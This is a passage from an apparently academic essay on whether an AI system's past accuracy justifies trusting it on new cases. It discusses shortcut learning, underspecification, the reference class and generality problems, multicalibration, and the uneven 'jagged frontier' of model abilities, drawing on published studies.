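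They distinguish underspecification from the case in which a shortcut improves the test score. When the tray rule scores 98% and the groove rule 95%, training for accuracy pushes every model towards the tray rule. If both rules score 100%, the data don't determine which one a model learns, and the result may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, a number that determines, among other things, a network's starting parameters.

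D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies scored almost the same on the ordinary test, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal particular weaknesses. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test gave little or no indication of its score on the altered pictures.

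Most of the damage was common to all the copies, since they lost 56 points on average and the seed made a difference of only a few. On some stress tests the spread was much smaller. It was 0.2 points on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in varied positions and settings. But similar averages can conceal different behaviour. Any two copies gave different answers, on average, to 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with about 25% of ordinary test pictures of the same kinds of object. (Many of these disagreements were between two wrong answers, as the copies were right on only 26% of ObjectNet.)

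The researchers found similar but weaker effects in medical networks. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random start of their final stage of training. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Ten networks for classifying skin conditions varied in accuracy by skin type, but the variation was hard to attribute to chance for only one skin type, and D'Amour and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory.

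A system's track record supports every rule that would have produced it. Training selects one of these rules, partly by accident, and the user doesn't know which. A developer can investigate by training several copies and comparing their answers on the new cases. If two copies with equally good records disagree about the dose for a premature baby, at least one is wrong, and the developer can't tell which from their records. Agreement is less informative, because all the copies may have learned the same shortcut.

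### A model that predicts orbits without Newton's laws

Foundation models are large models that developers train on one broad task, such as predicting the next item in a sequence, and then adapt to others. People who adapt them hope that predicting a sequence well requires some grasp of what produces it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this hope on planetary orbits. Kepler could predict where planets would be from geometrical patterns alone. Newton's laws explained those patterns and also let people answer new questions, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet.

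The researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. The network predicted the next position almost perfectly for solar systems outside its training data, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. For our own solar system, they gave the network the true force at 1% of the positions, and it predicted the rest poorly.

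For a larger test, the researchers gave the model force data from thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Searches on five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass, not on distance. When the predictions came from a simple comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

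This test is open to question because a planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same path whatever its mass, so its orbit doesn't reveal one of the quantities in Newton's formula. Vafa and colleagues reduced this concern by training another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses and supplying two known values from each trajectory, so that the network could pick up anything that stayed constant. The best-fitting formula was still wrong, with the force falling off exponentially with distance.

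Their results for the board game Othello suggest that such models instead learn only what their training task requires. Networks trained on millions of games nearly always proposed legal moves. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the position wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one. To predict the next move, the network had needed only enough information about the board to work out which moves were legal.

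An astronomer who needed the next position of a similar planet would still have good reason to use the orbit network. Its record of accuracy covers only positions and not forces, even though the two are closely related for a physicist who knows Newton's laws. The result also comes from a fairly small network trained only on orbits. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design did recover the law of gravity.

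### Sentence patterns and missing answers

Language models can pick up regularities in how people phrase questions. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied sentence patterns, meaning sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. They built a training set of 21,606 examples in which each subject area had its own pattern. For instance, statements linking places to countries followed one pattern, and statements linking works to their genres followed another. They further trained three sizes of OLMo 2, a family of open language models, on this set, then asked the models for the same facts in a familiar pattern and in one borrowed from another subject.

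| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy, usual pattern | Accuracy, borrowed pattern | Accuracy, usual pattern with key words replaced by antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 90% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 90% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 93% |

The models still gave the original answer when antonyms changed the sentence's meaning, but often failed when only the pattern was unfamiliar. The largest model was no more robust than the smallest. But when random words filled the usual pattern, accuracy fell to 24% or less, so the models were not responding to grammar alone.

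Shaib and colleagues deliberately used neutral wording, like "X has an association with Y", so the pattern was one of the few clues to what sort of answer they wanted. The experiment is therefore good evidence that language models will use such a regularity when the data contain one, but weaker evidence about how often ordinary training data do.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not trained. When they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to judge the sentiment of tweets, its accuracy on reworded instructions was 69% for the patterns they classed as familiar and 36% for the others. But they classed a pattern as familiar for a given question if the model had already answered that question correctly in that pattern. The other patterns were ones on which the model had already failed, so some drop was likely whatever the cause. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o results speculative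 because they could not confirm that the model had trained on the relevant data. They also did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

Medical exams are an obvious place to look for shortcuts, because models do so well on them. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026), four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly answered between 95.6% and 97.2% of 793 questions from the Japanese national medical examination. A model probably needs a great deal of medical knowledge to score this high, but the scores don't show whether it worked out each answer from the patient's details or recognised the option that usually goes with such details.

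*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models work out an answer or recognise a familiar one. It replaces the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers". A model that can work out the right treatment should reject the remaining options, while one that relies on recognising a familiar answer may pick the most plausible of them.

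A lower score on such questions does not prove that a model used a shortcut, because the new questions may be harder. To choose "none of the other answers", a candidate has to be confident that every other option is wrong, whereas the original question only required seeing that one option was better than the rest. If medical students took both versions and their scores fell by as much as the model's, the change of format would probably explain the model's drop too.

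Another approach is to grade a model's reasoning as well as its answer. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (2025) compares a model's written reasoning with explanations by medical experts. In one case it describes, flawed reasoning led to a correct answer, which an ordinary exam would have counted as a success. In another, Llama-3.3-70B followed partly correct reasoning to a wrong answer. These cases show that whether an answer is correct may not reflect the quality of the reasoning behind it, but they don't show how often this happens.

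### Objections to worrying about shortcuts

People and animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. (The story comes from a personal communication, not a published experiment.) Similarly, a student who memorises a chapter can beat one who understands it in a multiple-choice exam. So taking a shortcut doesn't show that a learned system is especially stupid. But the fact that people do it too is no reason to trust a model's test results more. If anything, it is a reason to trust the student's results less until the student is tested on questions that the chapter doesn't answer.

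A more serious objection is that larger models and more varied data remove many shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues tested a larger image network that had first trained on a much bigger collection of pictures, and it was much more robust than ResNet-50. Its accuracy was 86.2% rather than 75.9% on the ordinary test pictures, 55.5% rather than 19.7% on pixelated ones, and 52.0% rather than 25.9% on ObjectNet. But copies of the larger network still varied much more on some stress tests than on the ordinary test. Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that even large data sets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts. Models and their training data have grown much larger since then, so their observation is weak evidence about how many shortcuts remain.

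More data helps only if it breaks the accidental link. Another 10,000 photographs of tablets on their usual trays would leave the tray rule and the groove rule equally accurate. If 100 of 2,000 training photographs showed tablets on the wrong tray, the tray rule could be right on at most 95% of the 2,000, and a model could score higher in training by using the groove. Combining X-rays from two hospitals made the training data larger and more varied, but it also created the link between hospital and disease. Even so, the combined network scored higher in Indiana than either network trained on one source (0.815 against 0.756 and 0.725), although the confidence intervals overlap. A user who is told that a model was trained on varied data still needs to know whether the data varied in the respect that matters for the new task.

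The last objection is that a shortcut does no harm if it works everywhere the system will be used. Reliabilists can say that a wrong reason matters only when it leads to wrong answers. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* argues against this with the example of a Covid detector that relies partly on how much space an X-ray shows above the patient's shoulders. Researchers had taken the X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from different collections, which differed in this spacing. The paper argues that even if the detector is usually right, its user is a little like someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at 8:14. The belief is true but could easily have been false, so it is not knowledge.

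A busy hospital may reasonably care more about correct diagnoses than about knowledge in this sense. The tray rule will identify every tablet correctly if the technicians never change their trays. But it will always miss a tablet on the wrong tray, and the pharmacy probably bought the program to catch such mistakes. Zech and colleagues describe a similar danger with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a tube, and a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Such a network could do well in many hospitals, because doctors everywhere use chest tubes, but it might miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

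## The reference class problem and the choice of similar past tasks

A reference class is the group of past cases whose success rate we use to estimate the chance of success in a new case. The reference class problem is that every case belongs to many such groups, often with different success rates. For example, suppose a network detects collapsed lungs by the chest tubes used to treat them. Someone deciding how far to trust it on a new patient has to choose between its success rate for all patients with the condition and its success rate for untreated patients.

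Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named the problem, wrote that an event may fall into many reference classes, "from which different probabilities will result". John Venn had already given an example in the nineteenth century. To estimate the chance that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, will live to sixty-one, an insurer could look at Englishmen of fifty or at people with consumption, and would get a different answer from each group. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

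This advice doesn't help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, discuss a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% if we count him as a spectator, 10% if we count him as a Scout and 33% if we count him as a Canadian. Counts for overlapping classes rarely settle such a question, but here they show that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians would make 11 payers, but only 10 people paid, so one payer must be both a Scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both.

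Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), separates two problems. The metaphysical problem is what an event's probability is when different reference classes give different values. He dissolves it by treating conditional probability as basic. There is a probability that John Smith reaches sixty-one given that he is an Englishman of fifty, and another given that he has consumption, but there need not be an unconditional probability that he does. The epistemological problem is which of these conditional probabilities should guide our beliefs and decisions. Hájek concedes that this problem remains, and it is the one that users of a learned system face.

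### One question and five success rates

Suppose a doctor asks a language model, in Portuguese, whether a six-year-old who takes a drug for epilepsy can safely take a particular antibiotic. The hospital's pharmacist has a record of the model's checked answers. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Reference class | Questions checked | Right | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2,000 | 94% | 93% to 95% |
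| Drug interactions | 400 | 88% | 84% to 91% |
| Paediatrics | 300 | 81% | 76% to 85% |
| Portuguese, any subject | 200 | 96% | 92% to 98% |
| Drug interactions in children, in Portuguese | 4 | 3 of 4 | 19% to 99% |

The doctor's question belongs to all five classes. The Portuguese questions have the highest success rate, but if most of them were about football or geography, the 96% mainly shows that the model can handle the language. The 94% for medicine comes from many more questions, most of them about adults. The last class is the most relevant, but four answers are too few to show much, and its interval includes all four of the other success rates. Widening the class gives the pharmacist more cases and a narrower interval, but that interval describes the model's accuracy on a mixture of questions, many of them unlike the doctor's. The interval accounts for chance variation in the sample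 but doesn't correct for the irrelevant cases in it.

She can't work out the missing figure from the others either. Suppose 30 of the checked questions, including the four in Portuguese, were about drug interactions in children. She has only the totals in the table, which are 48 mistakes on drug interactions and 57 in paediatrics. The model could have got anywhere from one to 27 of those 30 questions wrong, so its success rate on them could be anything from 10% to 97%.

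A statistician might combine a broad class with a narrow one by counting the broad success rate as a certain number of extra cases. If the pharmacist counts the 81% for paediatrics as 20 cases and adds the four real ones, her estimate is (0.81 × 20 + 3)/24, or 80%. The estimate still depends on which broad class she chooses, since starting from drug interactions gives 86% and starting from Portuguese gives 92.5%.

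Thorn (2017), in *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, argues that a precise frequency for a broad class often supports a precise estimate for a narrower one, so we don't have to choose between the two classes. That seems reasonable when we know nothing that sets the narrower class apart. But the pharmacist knows that the model does worse than its medical average both on drug interactions and on children, so she has reason to expect lower accuracy on questions that involve both.

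### Grue and the need to argue for similarity

Choosing the class whose members are most similar to the new case requires deciding which similarities matter, and in 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that we can't decide this from past observations alone. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Until that date, every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two generalisations imply different colours, green and blue respectively, for the first emerald that someone examines afterwards.

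We can do the same with the pharmacist's first test. Call an answer "gright" if it is about an adult and right, or about a child and wrong. All 300 of the model's answers about adult doses were right, so they were all gright too. From this record, she could predict that the answer about the premature baby will be right, or that it will be gright and therefore wrong.

We can't dismiss "gright" just because its definition mentions adults and children. Someone who had grown up with "gright" could define a right answer as one that is gright if it concerns an adult and not gright if it concerns a child. Which word looks contrived depends on which one we start with. Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have already used successfully in predictions. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) quotes a later remark in which Goodman suspected that inductive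 practice teaches us what to count as similar more than similarity guides induction.

Generalisations of this odd form are sometimes true of learned systems, though nobody seriously expects emeralds to turn out blue. The program that learned the tray rule was right about tablets on their usual trays and wrong about tablets on swapped ones, which is the pattern "gright" describes. The pharmacist therefore needs an argument for similarity that draws on something besides the record. She might argue that a question's language makes little difference because the model gives the same answers to other medical questions in English and Portuguese, which she could check. To argue that children are like adults, she would need evidence from pharmacology, and for many drugs that evidence shows they differ. Experiments on how people judge similarity suggest that her own sense that two questions are alike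 is weaker evidence.

### The generality problem

Reliabilists face the same difficulty, because a particular process happens only once and only a type of process has a success rate. Conee and Feldman (1998) describe Smith, who sees a maple tree near the house and believes it is there. The chain of events from the light on the leaves to Smith's belief is an instance of seeing, seeing through a window, recognising trees by their leaves and many other types of process, some more reliable than others. Conee and Feldman argue that unless reliabilists can say which type counts, we can't use their theory to determine whether the belief is justified.

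Michael Bishop replied that reliabilists aren't the only ones with this problem. Anyone who defends a belief by pointing to the reliability of its source has to explain why their description of the source is the relevant one for judging its reliability. This includes people who cite a track record.

In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) applies the leading solutions to someone who believes what an AI system reports. Several of them classify the process by facts about the user, such as her evidence, her mental steps, or the words people would ordinarily use for what she did. None of these separates an easy question from a hard one, because she sees the same kind of answer either way. The process type is then just "believing the system", which is very broad.

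Another solution, by James Beebe, divides the process by every factor that affects its accuracy, but the dividing never stops. Buijsman borrows the example of someone who multiplies numbers by adding them. With positive whole numbers, this works only for 2 × 2. If we keep dividing, we end up with one type, "adding to multiply 2 by 2", that is always right, and another that is always wrong. Calling a process reliable would then mean only that it gave the right answer this time. The pharmacist would have the same problem with a reference class that contained only the new question. Its success rate would be either 0% or 100%, and she couldn't know which until she checked the answer.

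### Reliability near the case at hand

The broadest class, which contains every possible input, is no better. For an image classifier, most of those inputs are meaningless static, which it will usually label as some object anyway. Classifiers can also fail on realistic pictures. Buijsman cites an experiment by Alcorn and colleagues (2019) on a network that recognised vehicles perfectly in typical positions but misclassified 97% of their possible poses. It labelled a motor scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute, and an overturned school bus as a snowplough.

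Buijsman concludes that we should measure a learned system's reliability locally, over a limited range of cases around the one in question. If reliability meant accuracy over all possible inputs, hardly any learned system would be reliable and nobody could get a justified belief from one. He finds this implausible, because many systems do well on the inputs people actually give them. In his main example, programs that classify faces by gender were about 99% accurate for white men but only 65.3% accurate for the group on which they did worst. He thinks a user could be justified in believing such a program about a white man's face but not about a face from the other group.

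Buijsman limits the range by content and by input. If the system reports a hammer, we should look at its other reports of hammers and at the hammers it missed, since image classifiers recognise hammers and teapots much better than screens and printers. The inputs should differ from the actual one only by a small and plausible change, which excludes a face with a third eye. The system's accuracy within this range must also not be due to luck. Training on similar cases can provide that assurance, although Buijsman leaves a full account of it for later work.

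He argues that the simpler idea of measuring reliability under normal conditions is hard to apply to AI. The training data can't define what is normal, because developers may have left out ordinary cases. The designers' intentions can't define it either, because they can be too ambitious or too modest. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do many tasks its designers probably never had in mind.

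Buijsman's proposal needs a range of similar tasks of the right size. If the range includes little more than 2 times 2, adding the numbers instead of multiplying them will count as a reliable method. If the range is too large, strange cases will outweigh the ordinary ones. He accepts that the range must balance these two problems but gives no formula for choosing it.

It also needs a measure of distance between inputs. For loan applications, one can compare applicants' ages and incomes, but distance between texts is much harder to measure. If the doctor changes "40-year-old" to "4-year-old", she deletes one character but may completely change the right answer. Translating the whole question into Portuguese changes nearly every word and leaves the right answer the same. To treat the first change as large and the second as small, a measure would already have to account for what the answer depends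 on. To predict the model's accuracy, it would also have to reflect how well the model handles each change, which is what the pharmacist was trying to find out.

### Being right in nearby cases

Jonathan Vandenburgh sets a higher standard in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, holding that we should trust a system only if we can know that its outputs are correct, and that knowledge requires safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, meaning it is true in every nearby situation where the person would still hold it.

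He imagines a Covid detector that also reports Covid when a patient has SARS. In a hospital that hardly ever sees SARS, its reports can be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even a correct report is unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS and the doctor would still have believed it was Covid. So a doctor might know in one hospital, but not in the other, that a patient has Covid, even though the patient, the X-ray and the diagnosis are the same.

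Vandenburgh argues that we can't measure nearness by comparing data. If a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, the situation hardly changes but nearly every pixel of the X-ray may. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with a copy of a sick patient's, the two images are identical but the situations are very different. He suggests instead that a possibility is nearby if it is likely enough, given what the system reported. If 20 of every 100 patients whom the detector reports as having Covid really have SARS, SARS is a nearby possibility at any threshold below 20%. This makes nearness easier to measure, but it relies on a rate in a group of patients that someone has to choose.

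Safety does not require a system to resist every possible trick. A zoo visitor can know that she is looking at a zebra even though a painted mule would fool her, as long as zoos don't usually paint mules. The standard may be too strict for a hospital that has to act on probabilities, but it suggests a useful test. The pharmacist could ask the model about the same two drugs in slightly older or lighter children, and about related antibiotics, wherever she can look up the answer. If the model gets several wrong, a right answer about this child would be partly luck.

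### Many predictions at once

Roth and Tolbert accept that data can't determine the correct reference class for a single individual, but they argue that the problem becomes less serious when someone makes many predictions.

Suppose a second program estimates the chance that each of the language model's answers is right. Roth and Tolbert would call its estimates consistent with a reference class if their average over that class is close to the share of answers that were right. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, means that the estimates are consistent with many classes at once, even overlapping ones such as paediatrics and Portuguese.

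A developer can achieve this by correcting one class at a time. If the estimates for paediatric questions average 90% but only 81% of the answers were right, she lowers each of those estimates by nine points. Then she moves on to drug interactions, Portuguese and the rest, and returns to paediatrics if a later correction has made its average wrong again. Each correction reduces the squared error, which is the average squared gap between the estimate and the outcome (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one). The nine-point correction reduces it by 0.09², or 0.0081, on the paediatric questions. The squared error can't fall below zero, so the process ends after a limited number of sizeable corrections.

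Two programs can both pass all these checks and still give very different estimates for many individual answers. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) uses the questions on which they disagree as a new reference class. Suppose program A gives a higher estimate than program B on 200 questions, where A's estimates average 90% and B's average 70%. Staff check the language model's answers to those questions and find that 144, or 72%, are right. A's estimates were 18 points too high on average, so its developer lowers them by 18 points and compares the two programs again.

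If two programs' average predicted success rates for the same group of tasks differ by more than ε, at least one must be off by more than ε/2, and checking the answers will expose the error.

Roth and Tolbert give a sense of how much data and how many rounds this takes. Suppose both programs start with a squared error of at most 0.1, and their developers want them to agree to within five points on 95% of cases. Leaving out constant factors, that takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 labelled cases. A large company might have that many cases, but the pharmacist has a couple of thousand.

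The procedure guarantees agreement, but not truth. Roth and colleagues imagine a world in which it rains on a random half of all days. We can't determine from past weather whether each day had a 50% chance of rain or whether the rainy days were fixed in advance. Two forecasters who both say 50% every day agree, and they have no reason to change their forecasts until someone else predicts better.

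Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, who is among the 1% of people on whom two models still differ after being reconciled. They admit that they can say nothing about his true probability, but suggest that because such cases are rare, an institution could send them to a panel of experts.

### What calibration leaves open

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) criticises the claim, common in debates about fair algorithms, that a given risk score means the same thing for everyone if scores are calibrated within groups. Her example is Emily, a white woman of twenty with a risk score of 8. Among people with that score, the outcome the program predicts occurs in 80% of white people, 80% of twenty-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of white women of twenty. The program is calibrated by race and by age, but we can't tell from this which percentage applies to Emily.

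Adding more groups doesn't remove the difficulty, because any imperfect program is miscalibrated for some group, if only the group of people it is wrong about. Hu accepts that multicalibration may make predictions more accurate, but says it only approaches a solution to the reference class problem.

Höltgen says that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". He thinks that every probability is the output of some prediction method, and that people should choose a method that is calibrated on the sets of cases they care about. This works well for a hospital that wants to know how many of a system's answers will be wrong next year, but it is less help to a doctor with one child to treat. Höltgen acknowledges that when someone makes only a few grave decisions, calibration on such a small set is too much to hope for.

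Whichever view is right, the statistical methods need labelled cases from the population of interest, because each correction compares estimates with actual outcomes. Höltgen proves that past calibration is usually a good guide to future calibration, but only when both sets of cases come from the same population and the sample is unbiased. Roth and colleagues note that if the sample is skewed, two models that agree on 99% of it may disagree about a much larger share of the population. Two programs that developers reconciled on questions about adults could also agree about children and both be badly wrong. Reweighting can't correct this if the sample includes no children.

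If the model is right about 80% of the time when answering questions in Portuguese about drug interactions in children, the pharmacist would have to check about 250 such answers to estimate its accuracy to within five percentage points, and she has checked four. If she needs an answer for only one six-year-old, it would be quicker to look up the interaction.

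## Uneven capability and tasks that only look alike to people

With only four checked answers about drug interactions in children, the pharmacist will probably rely on her sense of which other questions are similar. She developed that sense by working with people. A colleague who can work out a dose for a baby can also count the tablets in a packet, so nobody tests both. Language models don't always follow this pattern. The jagged frontier is the irregular boundary between tasks a model does well and tasks it does badly, and it does not follow human judgements of difficulty or similarity. The likeness premise can therefore fail even when a careful user has compared the new task with the checked ones and found them alike.

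### The consultant experiment

The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), a journal article that began as a 2023 working paper. The researchers studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They randomly assigned each person to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts. Senior people at the firm designed the tasks to resemble the consultants' normal work.

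Eighteen of the tasks, some creative and some analytical, were within GPT-4's abilities. Consultants who used it completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers. The researchers chose another task, a business case, because it was outside GPT-4's abilities. Consultants with GPT-4 were about 19 percentage points less likely to solve it. *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the study by Business Data Solutions, gives success rates of 84.5% without AI and of 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with it.

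The consultants knew this kind of work well, but they still tended to rely on GPT-4 where it failed. The experiment measured people working with GPT-4, not GPT-4 alone, and a plausible wrong answer can mislead someone who would have done better without it. Since the researchers chose the business case so that GPT-4 would fail on it, the result shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

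### How people generalise from one answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) defines the human generalization function as the way a person who has seen a model answer one question revises her belief about how it will answer another.

To measure how people generalize from one answer to another, researchers recruited paid participants online. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then estimated again. The researchers didn't name the model. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles.

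For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Whether they would change it was fairly predictable from the text of the two questions. BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on the judgements, predicted this with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a baseline that used only whether the first answer was right. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. The average chance of a change, as predicted by BERT, was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

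These expectations matter because people decide which questions to give a model. Let h(x|f) be how often people give question x to model f, and let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's accuracy in use is then

Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x)),

summed over all questions. A better model gets more questions right, but it may also lead people to ask different questions.

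Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user sees that the first model is good only for arithmetic and gives it only arithmetic, so it is always right. She sees the second model do arithmetic and multivariable calculus and concludes that it can do all mathematics. If she gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it is right two thirds of the time. The second model therefore makes more mistakes in use, even though it can answer everything the first can and more.

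The second model also gives her correct answers in multivariable calculus that the first couldn't, so whether it is worse for her depends on how serious a mistake is. The researchers therefore scored eight real models under different assumptions about how much mistakes matter. A model's score rose with people's confidence that it would answer correctly on the questions it got right, and with their doubt on the questions it got wrong, multiplied by a weight α. Setting α = 1 represents a user who gives a model any question it will more likely than not get right, and α = 99 represents one who insists on 99% confidence. GPT-4 had the best score at α = 1 (0.569, where 1 is perfect) and the worst at α = 99 (0.379).

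The second result is weaker than it sounds. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at α = 99, and the calculation used BERT's predictions of what people would believe after seeing a single answer. At that weight, the score is roughly people's average doubt about a model on the questions it got wrong, so they would have been a little over 60% confident in any of the eight on those questions. This finding is more robust than GPT-4's last place, and it is a problem for anyone who uses her own expectations to decide which answers to check.

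### Errors on easy questions

Users can't safely skip checking a model's answers to easy questions, because models sometimes get those wrong too. In a *Nature* paper, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The models did better on questions that were easier for people, but even the most advanced made some mistakes on the easiest ones. These advanced models also declined to answer less often than earlier models and gave plausible wrong answers more often.

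Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, paired easy questions with harder ones that contained them. For example, the easy question is how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the hard one is how many windows there are if each bedroom has two. They estimated that when GPT-4 Turbo got the hard question right, it had a 92.2% chance of getting the easy one right, averaged over mathematics, coding and following instructions. For coding the figure was 88.1%, hardly more than its 85.5% accuracy on all the easy coding questions, so knowing that it had solved the harder coding problem gave a user little extra reason to trust it on the easier one.

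Some apparent mistakes on easy questions are due to errors in the test, in which case the record premise fails. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from 15 popular benchmarks by correcting wrong answers and removing ambiguous or contradictory questions. They removed 26 of 300 primary-school word problems. On 8 of the 14 benchmarks where they made the comparison, most of the models' apparent errors came from faulty questions.

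After the cleaning, all 24 models still made real errors, although the questions were all fairly simple. OpenAI's o3-mini, in its high-effort setting, got just 2 of 268 high-school mathematics questions wrong, but 35 of 164 in one of the reading tests. Many of the models also misinterpreted a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it" gets full of ink. They identified "it" as the pen instead of the coffee.

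A model's errors can depend on features of a problem that a person would not notice. Suppose a school has 67 classes of 66 pupils, and each bus seats 6. Dividing 4,422 by 6 gives exactly 737 buses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, did the division correctly but then rounded up to 738, explaining that there can't be a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake more often when the answer had few divisors, and 20% of the time when the answer was a prime number. A teacher who checked its work on school trips would have had no reason to think that primes mattered.

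These models date from January 2025 or earlier. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested a later model, GPT-5, which followed 95.9% of the instructions in a standard benchmark. They then wrote variants of each instruction, for instance by rephrasing it or changing the number of words it asked for. GPT-5 passed all ten versions of an instruction about 78% of the time. A model that failed 4.1% of prompts at random would pass all ten only 66% of the time, so the drop from 95.9% to 78% doesn't prove that the variants were harder for GPT-5. But GPT-5 failed at least one version of about a fifth of the instructions, so passing one version didn't guarantee that it would pass the others.

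Items that are easy for people can also be hard for models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) used 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*, in which players make words from seven letters. How often models missed a word correlated only 0.28 to 0.42 with how often 10,000 human players missed it. Between 83% and 91% of players found "data", "loll" and "acai", while 94% to 98% of the model set-ups missed them, even though "data" appears very often in the models' training text. The size of the gap is uncertain because most of the set-ups used small open models and the players could use hints.

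### An irrelevant passage in an economics exam

Another way to find hidden differences is to change a problem in a way that shouldn't matter. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 language models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem had a plain version and a version with a red herring, a passage of about 37 words that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. The models attempted each version several times, producing about 45,400 graded responses.

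The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason at length before answering were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell about as much (11.4 points, against 13.9 for models with no reasoning mode). The written arguments still looked sound. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the final answer followed from the model's stated reasoning in 86% of responses to plain problems and 85% of responses to those with a red herring.

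Akimitsu also asked each model to rate the difficulty of the plain problems without solving them. Most of the damage was on problems the models had rated easy.

| Model's own rating of the problem | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, with red herring | Loss (points) | Never solved in plain form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% |
| Second quarter | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% |
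| Third quarter | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% |
| Hardest quarter | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

The last column explains part of this pattern. If a model never solves a problem in its plain form, a red herring can't make it do worse, and the hardest quarter has three times as many such cases as the easiest. If we assume that these cases contribute no change, the average loss across the remaining cases is about 20 points in the easiest quarter and 11 in the hardest, which is a smaller difference than before. In Akimitsu's own regressions, the trend became weaker and statistically uncertain as he left out more of the problems that models rarely solved.

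People get distracted too, so the experiment doesn't show that only machines have this weakness. But it is still a warning that success on one task may not carry over to a nearly identical one. An economist who had watched a model solve the plain version would expect it to solve the same problem with an extra paragraph, and the model's own rating of the problem as easy would have wrongly reassured her.

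### Gans's bridge

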